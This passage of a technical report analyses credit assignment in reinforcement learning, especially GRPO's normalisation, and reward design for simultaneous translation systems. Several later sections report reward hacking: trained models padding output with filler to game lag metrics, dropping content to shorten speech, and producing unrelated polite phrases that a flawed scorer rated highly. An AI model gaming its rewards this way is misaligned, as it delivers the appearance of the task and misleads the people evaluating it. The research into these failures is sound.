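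They tried two ways to reduce flicker. *Masking* hides the last $k$ words of an unfinished sentence, much like the hold-n rule described earlier. *Biased search* favours the words already on the screen. If the model gives a word probability $p$, the system uses

$$p' = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,d,$$

where $d$ is 1 for the word already displayed at that position and 0 for any other. The bias stops at the first word that differs from the old caption.

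Suppose the screen shows "spoke", $\beta$ is 0.3, and after a new source word the model gives "met" a probability of 0.7 and "spoke" 0.3. The adjusted scores are 0.49 for "met" and 0.51 for "spoke", so a system choosing one word at a time keeps "spoke". When the verb arrives and "met" rises to 0.98, the caption changes. The bias prevents changes based on weak evidence, but it can keep a wrong word on the screen for longer.

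They tested both methods on English TED talks translated into German.

| Method | BLEU | Delay until text settles | Normalised erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 s | 2.11 |
| Bias, $\beta = 0.5$ | 20.03 | 3.00 s | 0.72 |
| Masking, $k = 10$ | 20.40 | 5.98 s | 0.53 |
| Bias 0.5 and masking 5 | 20.17 | 4.11 s | 0.12 |

Bias shortened the delay because words settled sooner, while masking lengthened it. Together they removed most of the flicker with little change in quality or delay. The same settings worked for six other target languages, where erasure fell to between 0.01 and 0.11 and BLEU dropped by at most one point.

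The 2020 study compared re-translation with systems that can only add words. Re-translation that erased fewer than one word for every five in the final text clearly outperformed wait-k. It did about as well as the adaptive monotonic-attention system from the same group, and better at several levels of delay when translating from English to French. This suggests that a few revisions can make up for a simple policy.

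Some of the advantage came from training, however. Half of the training examples were sentence pairs cut short by the same proportion in both languages. With this training, the system beat wait-k at almost every delay even when it could make no revisions. The version with few revisions did much worse without this training.

Retranslating the same words also takes more computation. Arivazhagan and colleagues considered this a minor problem because modern hardware could translate a sentence in about a tenth of a second. *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Re-Translation* (2025) reduces the computation by reusing the previous caption, since most updates change only its end.

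Researchers disagree about how much flicker bothers people. *Navigating the Minefield of MT Beam Search in Cascaded Streaming Speech Translation* (2024) reports that users care more about a responsive display than a stable one. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) argues that revisions make a translation harder to process, and uses a system that only adds words. The better choice probably depends on the audience. Someone following a football commentary may prefer fast captions, while someone taking notes at a lecture may prefer stable ones so they don't have to correct what they've copied.

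### Words that stay provisional for a while

Zheng and colleagues let the system revise only the end of its translation so far. At each step, it commits one word and shows up to $w$ further words that it may still change. In their example, the system has committed "his" and provisionally added "welcome to". The next Chinese word means "agreement", so the system replaces "welcome" and continues with "to President".

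A window of up to five words kept the revision rate under 8% for translation between Chinese and English, much lower than with re-translation. The provisional words reduced the delay but did not by themselves improve the final translation. Quality improved by as much as 3.1 BLEU when the system also used the provisional words to compare several possible continuations.

A window lets the system show words earlier, but it does not give the system more time to correct them before they become permanent. In the Bush sentence, wait-2 commits "met", the third English word, after reading four Chinese words, and the Chinese verb is the seventh. With a window, "met" appears sooner but still becomes permanent after the fourth Chinese word. A wait-5 system would commit the third English word only after reading seven Chinese words, in time to correct it, and a window of two would let the audience see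 "met" provisionally after five.

David Schlangen and Gabriel Skantze's model of incremental dialogue describes such changes in general terms. A dialogue system consists of modules that pass each other small pieces of information. For example, one module recognises speech and another works out what the user wants. Each module can *add* a piece, *revoke* one that turns out to be wrong, or *commit* to one, after which it can't revoke it. Zheng and colleagues' system adds "welcome" and then revokes it, but commits to "his".

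The model also records which pieces depend on which others. If the speech recogniser adds "3 pm", another module may add a request to book that time. If the recogniser later revokes "3 pm", the system can find the request and revoke it too. Without this record, the system might correct the time in its transcript but leave the request unchanged.

### Captions, speech and bookings

Revoking a commitment inside a system does not undo its effects outside. If a speaker says "3 pm" and then changes it to 4 pm, a captioning system can replace the time on the screen. Most viewers will see the right time, but anyone who wrote down "3 pm" and looked away will miss the correction, because nothing draws attention to it.

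An interpreter can't remove "3 pm" from the listeners' memory, so re-translation is unsuitable for live speech. The interpreter has to say something like "sorry, 4 pm", which takes longer than changing a caption but lets everyone still listening hear that the time has changed. Zheng and colleagues suggest using their provisional words in spoken translation by letting the speech synthesiser look ahead at them before it says them. The system can revise these words only because nobody has heard them yet.

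A software agent may have booked the room by the time the user changes the request. It then has to cancel that booking and make the new one. If the booking program has also sent invitations, the agent must tell everyone who received them about the change. A colleague may already have moved another meeting to be free at 3 pm, and the agent can't reverse that because it doesn't know about it.

The value of a repaired mistake therefore depends on what other people have done before the repair, and that value determines how confident an agent should be before acting. In the earlier translation example, a corrected verb kept 0.7 of its value. A corrected booking may keep nearly all of its value if the agent cancels within seconds, but very little if it cancels the next morning.

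## How a final score reaches an early decision

If the translator in the Bush sentence can't correct a wrong verb, saying "met" early is worthwhile only when the probability that "met" is correct is above 0.9. During training, the system receives only final scores, not this threshold. Whether the threshold it learns ends up near 0.9 depends on how the training method uses those scores to change early decisions.

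### One number for the whole run

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ after the history $s_t$, and $R(\tau)$ for the final score of trajectory $\tau$. Training tries to raise the average score

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

The probability of a trajectory is a long product. Some factors are the policy's own choices, and others are outside its control, such as the speaker's next word. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. The gradient of $P_\theta$ equals $P_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

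$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make one decision more likely, and the same number $R$ multiplies every term. The decision to say "met" after four words gets the same multiplier as the choice of the last word in the sentence.

Training methods usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average score, from $R$. Training then makes the decisions in below-average runs less likely. The subtraction doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline is the same whichever action the policy takes, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 and the changes cancel. The difference is an estimate of the *advantage*, or how much better the result was than the average.

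If a translator with a single choice guesses with probability $g$ and otherwise waits, its average score is $gp + 0.9(1-g)$. This rises with $g$ only when $p$ is above 0.9, so final scores alone lead to the right threshold.

At $p = 0.8$, guessing scores 0.1 more than waiting in about four runs out of five, but 0.9 less in the rest, so waiting scores higher on average. A training method that changed the relative sizes of these gains and losses could lead the agent to guess instead.

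### When the outcome is enough

The same reasoning works for a decision followed by many others. The true value of an action after a given history is the average final score of all the runs that took it at that point, which includes the effects of everything that tends to follow. In the earlier map task, the value of filling in the first starting point would come from averaging the final scores of many runs that did so, with no separate score for that step.

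Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this for learning from stored trajectories. They fit a reward to each step so that the rewards in a run add up to its recorded total, then train on those rewards. The resulting error is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/N},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of trajectories, and $C$ measures how well the stored data cover the steps that a new policy would take. Researchers had expected to need data covering whole trajectories, which is a far harder requirement. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome feedback does worse than process feedback in practice, the training algorithms are probably to blame.

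Their result doesn't account for differences that grow only as a power of $H$, and these can be large. In the bound above, ten times the length requires a thousand times the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that labeling every step, rather than only the final result, reduces the number of examples needed to learn to check a chain of reasoning by a factor of about 6.7 for a 20-step chain and about 21.7 for a 100-step chain.

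Event forecasting provides some evidence that training on final outcomes can improve early judgments. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to search the news and report probabilities for an event at several dates before anyone knew the result, and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. Training on several dates per event instead of one lowered the Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

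Each of those forecasts had its own score, which is easier to learn from than one score for a whole run. Ye and colleagues also tried a version in which the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. This version did slightly worse, possibly because the model wasn't rewarded for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

The argument for outcome feedback holds only if the score counts every bad consequence, the policy tries the alternatives, there are enough runs to average out luck, and the updates preserve the relative sizes of gains and losses.

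**Counting every penalty.** If the score ignored delay, waiting would be worth 1 and the translator would never guess. If it treated a repaired mistake as worth 0.95 instead of 0.7, guessing would beat waiting at any probability. The designer's numbers set the threshold for guessing, even if nobody thinks of them that way. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to decline questions they can't answer, points out that a common scheme of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining makes an attempt worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one half. This scheme applies the same threshold to trivia and medical questions.

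A policy has to try a commitment to learn its value. In the single-choice example, if $g$ is a logistic function of one parameter, the derivative of the average score with respect to that parameter is $g(1-g)(p-0.9)$. A translator that guesses 1% of the time therefore learns about 25 times more slowly than one that guesses half the time.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model never produces a correct answer and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Small agents come close to this at the start of training. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed 96.5% of its early attempts at long tasks, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. But human annotators and a language model judged 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts to contain something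 useful for training, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

### Why long runs need more data

It takes many guesses to average out luck. At $p = 0.8$, the score of a guess has a standard deviation of 0.4, while the average scores for guessing and waiting differ by 0.1. It takes 64 guesses for that difference to be twice the standard error. At $p = 0.88$, the difference is only 0.02, and reaching twice the standard error takes more than 1,000 guesses.

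Later decisions add random variation to the same score. If the score were the sum of 20 unrelated guesses like this one, judging the first guess equally well would take at least 1,280 runs instead of 64.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound: when the total score stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate from one run of $H$ decisions is at most $CH$, where $C$ here limits the average squared size of one decision's contribution. The contributions of successive decisions behave like the steps of a random walk, as *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes, so their variances add up. The final score then multiplies the sum of all the contributions. A task with twice as many steps may therefore need twice as many runs per update.

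When every step has to be right, the gradient itself shrinks as the task gets longer, although Wei and colleagues assume it does not. *h1* (2025) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio for one step is then roughly proportional to the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 20-step chain succeeds 12% of the time and a 50-step chain only 0.5% of the time. The longer task therefore needs about 24 times as many attempts to teach the agent the same early step.

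Real agents run longer than this. Agents in one study of software repairs averaged about 64 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

### GRPO and the lost size of a mistake

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, reduces noise by comparing several attempts at the same input. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and developers now use it widely for language models, including some of the translation systems in the next section. For a group of $G$ attempts with final scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, every decision in attempt $i$ receives the advantage

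$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In training, all the attempts in a group usually translate the same recorded sentence, so they share an ending. If one attempt is right to guess "met", every other attempt that guesses "met" is right too.

The following calculation is original to this report. It uses the earlier payoffs without repair, where a right guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and waiting earns 0.9. The group in this example contains one guess and one wait.

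| Advantage of the guess | If "met" is right | If "met" is wrong | Training favours guessing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the mean | +0.05 | −0.45 | $p > 0.9$ |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | $p > 0.5$ |

Subtracting the mean preserves the right threshold for guessing. The mean is 0.95 when the guess is right and 0.45 when it is wrong, but in each case GRPO subtracts the same number from the guess and the wait, so the difference between them stays the same. If the guess is right with probability $p$, its average advantage is $0.05p - 0.45(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the threshold. The standard deviation is 0.05 when the guess is right and 0.45 when it is wrong, so a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.45 become the same size. The average advantage of guessing is then $p - (1-p)$, which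 is positive whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong.

Adding more attempts doesn't change this. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the group guesses and the rest wait. The group still contains only two different scores, and the advantage of each guess is

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},$$

with a plus sign if "met" is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The translator chooses before the verb arrives, so $f$ doesn't depend on the ending. On average, each guess receives $(2p-1)\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which changes sign at one half for every mix. Groups in which everyone guesses or everyone waits have identical scores and contribute nothing.

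At $p = 0.6$, this training rewards a guess that loses 0.3 on average compared with waiting. The average loss can be much larger when mistakes are worse, because the threshold stays at 0.5 for any payoffs in which a right guess beats waiting and waiting beats a wrong guess. If a wrong action scores −9 and the agent can't repair it, the agent should act only above 0.99, but GRPO would still encourage it to act at 0.6. The division can also make a policy too cautious. If delay were so harmful that waiting scored only 0.3, the right threshold would be 0.3, and training would again move it to 0.5.

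The effect weakens when scores in a group vary for other reasons, such as word choices elsewhere in the sentence. Suppose half of a large group guesses and these other choices add independent variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. That variation enters the denominator for both endings and makes the two standard deviations more alike. Guessing is then reinforced when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > 9\,\sqrt{\frac{0.0025+\sigma^2}{0.2025+\sigma^2}}.$$

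| Other variation, $\sigma$ | Threshold for guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.89 |

The distortion may therefore be small for a long translation with many uncertain word choices. It is worst when one risky decision accounts for most of the difference between attempts, and it could grow during training as the policy becomes more consistent about everything else.

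It also matters whether the attempts in a group share an ending. If a simulated user drew a new ending for each attempt, all large groups would contain right and wrong guesses in similar proportions, so their standard deviations would be about the same. Dividing by this nearly constant value would change the size of the update but not its direction. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO recovers the correct direction in this way as groups of independent attempts grow.

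### What others have found about the division

In 2025, Liu and colleagues criticised the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all the attempts score the same and the standard deviation is small. They proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. It also removes a separate division by answer length, which had penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Dr. GRPO is the same, up to a constant factor, as an older method that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

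*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the extra weight for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. At a success rate of $q$, the weight is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 2 when half the attempts succeed and about 10 when 1% do. With or without the division, the goal of training is for the model to solve every problem.

A translator may be trained on two sentences that begin with the same words and end differently, one with a meeting and one with a speech. GRPO treats them as separate questions and gives extra weight to the meeting sentence, where guessing and waiting score almost the same. But the translator has to act before it knows the ending, so it must make one decision for both. The extra weight can therefore reverse which action it prefers, whereas with maths problems the same bias only changes how much each problem counts in training.

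The closest published parallel is *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no result, using rewards that should have favoured the true probability. In a synthetic test with 20 categories, GRPO pushed the stated probability to the maximum of 0.99 when the true value was above one half, and to the minimum of 0.01 when it was below. The average calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a language model predicting the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely differed, because it depended only on which side of one half each prediction fell, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

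Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. In large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing the probability of each outcome by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same algebra gives a check on the "met" example, where the spreads are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9. A true probability of 0.5 becomes

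$$\frac{0.5/0.1}{0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9} = 0.9,$$

so training treats an even chance as if it had reached the proper threshold. In their forecasting experiments, the division gradually worsened the probabilities while accuracy stayed about the same.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that with two attempts the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. It also shows that subtracting the mean does harm when part of an attempt's reward depends on the other attempts, as with a bonus for being different, because the subtraction trains the policy to make attempts that lower the others' scores. With two attempts per question, a bonus that depends only on how different they are cancels out entirely. This matters to anyone who adds such a bonus to keep the policy trying both guessing and waiting.

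*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another bias in GRPO's comparisons that arises because groups with identical scores drop out. The division rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Locating the decision that mattered

Dropping the division preserves the right threshold but still gives every decision in a run the same advantage. Researchers have tried many ways to separate the effect of one decision from luck in the rest of the run. Zhang's survey found 56 such methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026.

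**Learned value functions.** PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network, called a *critic*, to predict the final score from what has happened so far. An accurate critic would estimate the value of guessing "met" early at 0.8 and the value of waiting at 0.9. Training can then credit the guess with 0.8 immediately, instead of with a 1 or 0 that depends on luck. If the critic wrongly estimates the value of the guess at 0.95, training favours guessing over waiting, and collecting more runs for each update doesn't correct the error.

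Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In Pendulum, a simple control task, GRPO without the division was ahead of PPO with only 4 attempts per update when each attempt lasted 5 actions, but it needed about 65,000 to match or overtake PPO when each lasted 200. For language model agents working in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts per update, the largest number tested, although each setting had just one training run.

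The critics in these experiments were given information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. A critic for translation could likewise be given the final verb. This doesn't bias the baseline if the hidden information is independent of the action given the history. The verb doesn't depend on whether the translator guesses, so the critic can use it to calculate the baseline subtracted from both choices.

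**Hindsight credit.** This method, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks how much more likely an action becomes once we know the result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, write the ratio as

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, R)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $h$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given the history and the final score. Suppose the translator guesses half the time and $p = 0.8$. Then 40% of runs score 1, 10% score 0 and 50% score 0.9. Every run that scored 1 or 0 included a guess, so the ratio for guessing is $1/0.5 = 2$ in both cases. Weighting the scores by this ratio gives $2(0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0) = 0.8$, the correct value of a guess. If a dropped connection ruined some runs, guesses and waits would be equally common among them, the ratio would be 1, and the failures would count equally against both choices.

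$h$ is hard to estimate for a language model, since doing so takes either extra runs with different actions or a second model. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates it with the agent's own model, after showing it the result, and acknowledges that small models may not reason well enough to give precise credit. In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a second model to fill in a missing action from the rest of the run, including what came later. They treat an action as important if this model gives it a higher probability than the policy did. But an action can be easy to reconstruct without being a good choice. For example, a booking for 3 pm leaves a 3 pm confirmation in the log, which makes the booking easy to fill in even if the user wanted 4 pm.

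He and colleagues avoid estimating $h$ by directing more of the update to choices the policy was uncertain about. They show that a word can carry much information about the result only if the policy was uncertain when choosing it. The drawback is that an agent that habitually commits early with great confidence receives less correction for doing so.

**Rerunning from the decision.** A training system can return to the moment before a decision, try each action several times and compare the average results. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between two actions if the system restores everything that affects the result and continues in the same way after each action.

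A written log may not be enough to determine whether acting early helped. Suppose an assistant books early exactly when the user sounds hurried, the transcript doesn't record tone of voice, and every run succeeds. The log would look the same whether early booking helps hurried users or harms unhurried ones. Zhang gives a simple mathematical example of this kind, in which no analysis of the text could determine even whether the action helped or hurt.

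A translation system can easily return to an earlier point by reloading the source and output so far. But if every new run continues with the same recorded sentence, the president meets Putin in all of them, and "met" is always right. The runs average over the translator's later choices but not over what the speaker might have said. To estimate $p$, the system needs different endings for the same opening. It could collect them from other sentences, though long openings rarely recur word for word, or generate them with a language model, though the estimate would then depend on the accuracy of that model's predictions. For software agents, repeated trials also require a test environment, since an agent can't unsend a real email.

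Jia and colleagues support a related use of such runs. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under any fixed policy gives the right optimum, while rewarding it by its expected final score can fail, for example by counting the same future score more than once. A translator who waits would collect 0.9 for deciding to wait and another 0.9 for the next step, so waiting would look better than an immediate guess worth 0.95. With the advantage reward, a forced next step adds nothing because its advantage is zero.

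**Comparisons from the same state.** GiGPO avoids extra runs by comparing different attempts at a task that reached the same state. If several household agents stand in front of the same closed fridge, it compares the final results of those that opened it with those of the agents that walked away. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes a later method, GraphGPO, that merges all the attempts into one graph and scores each step by how much closer it brought the agent to the goal.

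In translation, attempts at the same sentence often share a state, but they also share the sentence's ending. One version of GiGPO divides its comparisons by their standard deviation. In the "met" example, this would bring back the 0.5 threshold at the step where GiGPO was supposed to improve credit assignment.

### Results for agents in 2026

Researchers often compare these methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the following success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Its PPO figures come from an earlier paper. Its own method, DM-PRM, uses another model to judge whether each step made progress.

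| Method | Credit for individual steps | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned value function | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | None | 66.3% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | Comparisons between identical states | 86.3% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | Progress through a graph of attempts | 88.6% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | Judged progress | 90.0% | 72.2% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | Graph and judged progress | 94.0% | 75.9% |

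Step-level credit made a large difference, especially in ALFWorld, where an attempt can last 50 steps. PPO's weak results don't fit easily with Wei and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when each update uses few attempts. But Wei's team gave its critics access to hidden information and pretrained the maths critics, which may explain some of the gap.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined where the improvement comes from. In early ALFWorld runs, 59% to 64% of groups had the same result in every attempt, which gave GRPO no training signal. The paper's method, FAULT, has the agent diagnose its own errors and estimates from past results how much each type of error matters. It obtained a usable signal from 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO.

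Another test measured whether each method penalised the step that a separate language model identified as decisive in a failed run. On a scale where 1 means always ranking that step first, FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266. GiGPO was barely better than chance at finding the decisive mistake, even though it greatly improved success rates. It may help mainly by getting some training signal from more groups.

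Part of FAULT's advantage came from first training the model to diagnose errors. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this step raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 49.3% to 71.6%. From the same starting point, GiGPO reached 80.6% and FAULT reached 91.0%. On much shorter question-answering tasks, FAULT did slightly worse than both GRPO and GiGPO, as one would expect if locating errors matters more in long runs.

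These agents know the full request from the start, so they may be unsure where the cup is, but not whether the user will ask for a plate instead. The results support assigning credit more precisely in long tasks, but they don't test whether this improves decisions made before the request is complete.

### A judge who knows the ending

Some of these methods give the judge the outcome of the run. Fan and colleagues give their judging model a log whose last line shows whether the attempt succeeded, and FAULT's diagnoses also use the result. Knowing the result helps to find what caused a failure, but the cause can be a sound decision.

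With repair, guessing "met" at $p = 0.8$ is worth 0.94, and waiting is worth 0.90. One guess in five is still wrong, which lowers that run's score from 1 to 0.7. A judge looking for the step that caused the trouble will correctly pick the early verb. If training then subtracts an extra penalty $\delta$ from every wrong guess, it counts the same mistake twice, and the average value of guessing falls to $0.94 - 0.2\delta$. Any penalty above 0.2 makes guessing look worse than waiting, even though guessing is the better choice.

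Praising lucky guesses causes the opposite error. Without repair, guessing at $p = 0.8$ is worth 0.80, but a bonus of more than 0.125 for each correct guess would make it look better than waiting. Baron and Hershey found that people make both mistakes when they judge decisions by their results. A language model trained on human writing may well do the same.

A judge that knows how an attempt ended can still recognize useful steps. In ALFWorld groups where every attempt failed, Fan and colleagues' model still gave high scores to steps such as opening the fridge and taking the potato. Those steps were plainly part of the task, though. An early guess may be harder to judge, because it can be reasonable and still turn out to be the only thing that went wrong.

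FAULT has a partial safeguard. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and penalizes a type of error only if it is associated with failure. If early guesses usually worked and the agent recorded all of them, they would not be penalized. But an agent with access to the result may record an early guess as an error only when the run failed. The recorded errors would then be associated with failure even if the guesses were sound.

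Developers can prevent this by hiding from the judge everything that comes after the commitment, but the judge must then estimate how likely the guess is to succeed. They can check those estimates against many sentences with similar openings, counting both the guesses that worked and those that failed.

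## Reinforcement learning in simultaneous translation systems

The examples so far gave a correct verb a value of 1 if it came promptly and 0.9 if it came late. Real translation systems have no such preset values, so their developers have to build a reward from automatic measures of quality and delay. Gu and colleagues, for example, used a weighted sum of the two in 2016. Some newer systems score only the finished translation, while others score each chunk of speech or each partial translation.

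### One score for the whole translation

In *SeqPO-SiMT*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate between Chinese and English while the text arrives a few words at a time. After each chunk, the model can write any number of words, or none. It receives a score only after the last chunk. The score combines average lagging with COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation.

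The model makes five attempts at each sentence, and GRPO compares them. Xu and colleagues normalise quality and delay separately within the group. If $q$ is an attempt's normalised quality and $L$ its normalised lag, the reward is

$$r = 2q - L.$$

Every decision in the attempt gets this same number.

This improved both quality and timing. On news translated from English into Chinese, the model scored 87.4 on COMET with a lag of 4.4 words, compared with 85.5 and 5.0 before reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figures, a gain of 1.13 COMET points and a reduction in lag of 6.17 words, differ from these because they compare the new model at its fast setting with the old one at its slow setting. Two quality measures that were not in the reward also improved, and professional interpreters preferred the new translations more often in a test of 100 sentences.

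The method depends on a threshold for $L$, below which shortening the lag further does not increase the reward. When Xu and colleagues removed this threshold, the average lag fell below zero, COMET scores kept falling, and the model wrote many meaningless tokens.

Average lagging measures delay relative to an ideal translator that writes at an even pace, so a system can reduce its measured lag by writing extra words early. If a system reads two of the seven words in the Bush sentence, writes 13 words of filler, then reads the rest and writes one more word, its average lag is −0.9 words, compared with 2 for the wait-2 translation. More filler would lower the figure further.

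### Empty words and hurried speech

ByteDance's *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) reports a similar problem in a speech-to-speech translation system. Part of the reward penalises the average number of chunks the system waits before each piece of output. Any output ends the wait, and when this penalty dominated training, the model produced trivial translations.

A reward for speech length also allowed a shortcut. It was meant to make the output take about as long as a reference translation, but its formula subtracted points only for speech that ran too long. When the developers trained on that reward alone, the speech became about a third shorter, partly because the model left content out. BLEURT, another learned measure of quality, fell from 56.4 to 48.3 for translation into English and from 58.0 to 46.4 for translation into Chinese. Adding a quality reward brought BLEURT back to roughly its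 old level, with speech about 15% shorter than before training.

In *NaturalFlow*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the awkward pauses that simultaneous systems leave between chunks. They trained a French-to-English model on pairs of translations, with one in each pair marked as better. In one experiment, the better translation had to be among the 20% of candidates with the least silence and beat the original model's average BLEU score. The trained model almost stopped pausing, but it spoke too fast to be understood, and a transcript of its speech had a BLEU score of 1.5. The quality requirement for the preferred translations did not stop the model from cutting pauses much further than those examples did.

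The final method treats the least silent fifth as bad examples and prefers the next fifth. It scored 25.3 BLEU on the same test, compared with 30.25 for the original model, so removing pauses still reduced quality on short clips, though hardly at all on longer recordings. On clips where the original had paused most, listeners preferred the new speech in 55% of comparisons and the original in 34%.

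Models probably find these shortcuts early because a single habit, such as adding filler, reduces the delay in every sentence, while improving the translation requires different words each time. Even in Xu and colleagues' successful run, the lag dropped quickly, then slowly rose. They think the model learned to be fast before it refined its translations.

### Counting speed only when the translation is good

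*Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (Ouyang, Ding et al., 2026) makes the reward for speed depend on translation quality. Its method, HPO, scores each sentence with MetricX, a learned quality measure that runs from −25 to 0. The reward uses a sentence's actual delay if it scores at least −5, and a delay of 10 seconds otherwise, so the model gains nothing from translating sooner until the translation is acceptable.

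HPO averages the sentence scores over a recording of up to 67 seconds, normalises quality and delay separately across 16 attempts, and subtracts half the normalised delay from the normalised quality. Ouyang and colleagues compared several versions of the reward by training the same supervised model with each one.

| Reward | Delay | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 1,216 ms | 0.7348 | 44.50 |
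| Normalised quality and delay | 1,555 ms | 0.7977 | 41.11 |
| The same, with a floor on delay as in SeqPO-SiMT | 1,805 ms | 0.8058 | 42.18 |
| Quality threshold for the whole recording | 1,544 ms | 0.8157 | 42.78 |
| Quality threshold for each sentence (HPO) | 1,383 ms | 0.8234 | 43.37 |

The sentence-level threshold gave the best COMET score and the shortest delay of the four trained models. With a threshold for the whole recording, the model can still be rewarded for translating a sentence quickly but badly if the other sentences raise the average. Applying the threshold to each sentence prevents this.

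With a threshold of −3, the delay grew substantially, probably because the model reached the required quality less often and so had less incentive to be quick. With a threshold of −7 or −9, the model translated faster but less well.

None of these papers calculates how confident the model must be before such a reward favours a guess, but the "met" example allows a rough estimate. Suppose the model guesses the verb in half the attempts in a group and waits in the other half, and the attempts differ in no other way. The attempts with a guess are always faster, and their translations are as good as the others if the guess is right and worse if it is wrong. SeqPO-SiMT and HPO both give quality twice the weight of delay, so on HPO's scale the rewards are as follows.

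| Reward for a guess | If "met" is right | If "met" is wrong | Training favours guessing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality threshold | +0.5 | −0.5 | $p > 0.5$ |
| Quality threshold, and the wrong verb takes the sentence below it | +0.5 | −1.5 | $p > 0.75$ |

HPO's rule makes the model more careful because a wrong guess loses credit for speed as well as quality. But normalisation removes the size of the loss, so the answer is 0.75 whether the wrong verb is poor or disastrous. In real training, attempts differ in many other ways and a recording contains many sentences, so one verb has much less influence than it does here.

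Ouyang and colleagues also compared 100 translations from before and after training. In 28% of cases, the trained model waited for useful context and produced smoother wording. In another 10%, it was more accurate. For example, it correctly translated "counterfactual", which the old model had translated as "contract template". In 6%, the trained model left something out, such as the explanation that part of a program might contain errors "as they are grayed out".

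A threshold can't help if the quality score is wrong. To score each sentence, the training program has to match the model's output with the reference translation. An older matching program always assigns some of the output to every reference sentence, even when the two are unrelated. A model trained with this program learned to produce polite phrases unrelated to the source. For example, it translated "There is a technique element too" as the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored this translation −0.53, which is almost perfect. HPO uses a different matching program that can leave a sentence unmatched, and it gives unmatched sentences the worst possible scores for both quality and delay.

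### Scoring partial translations

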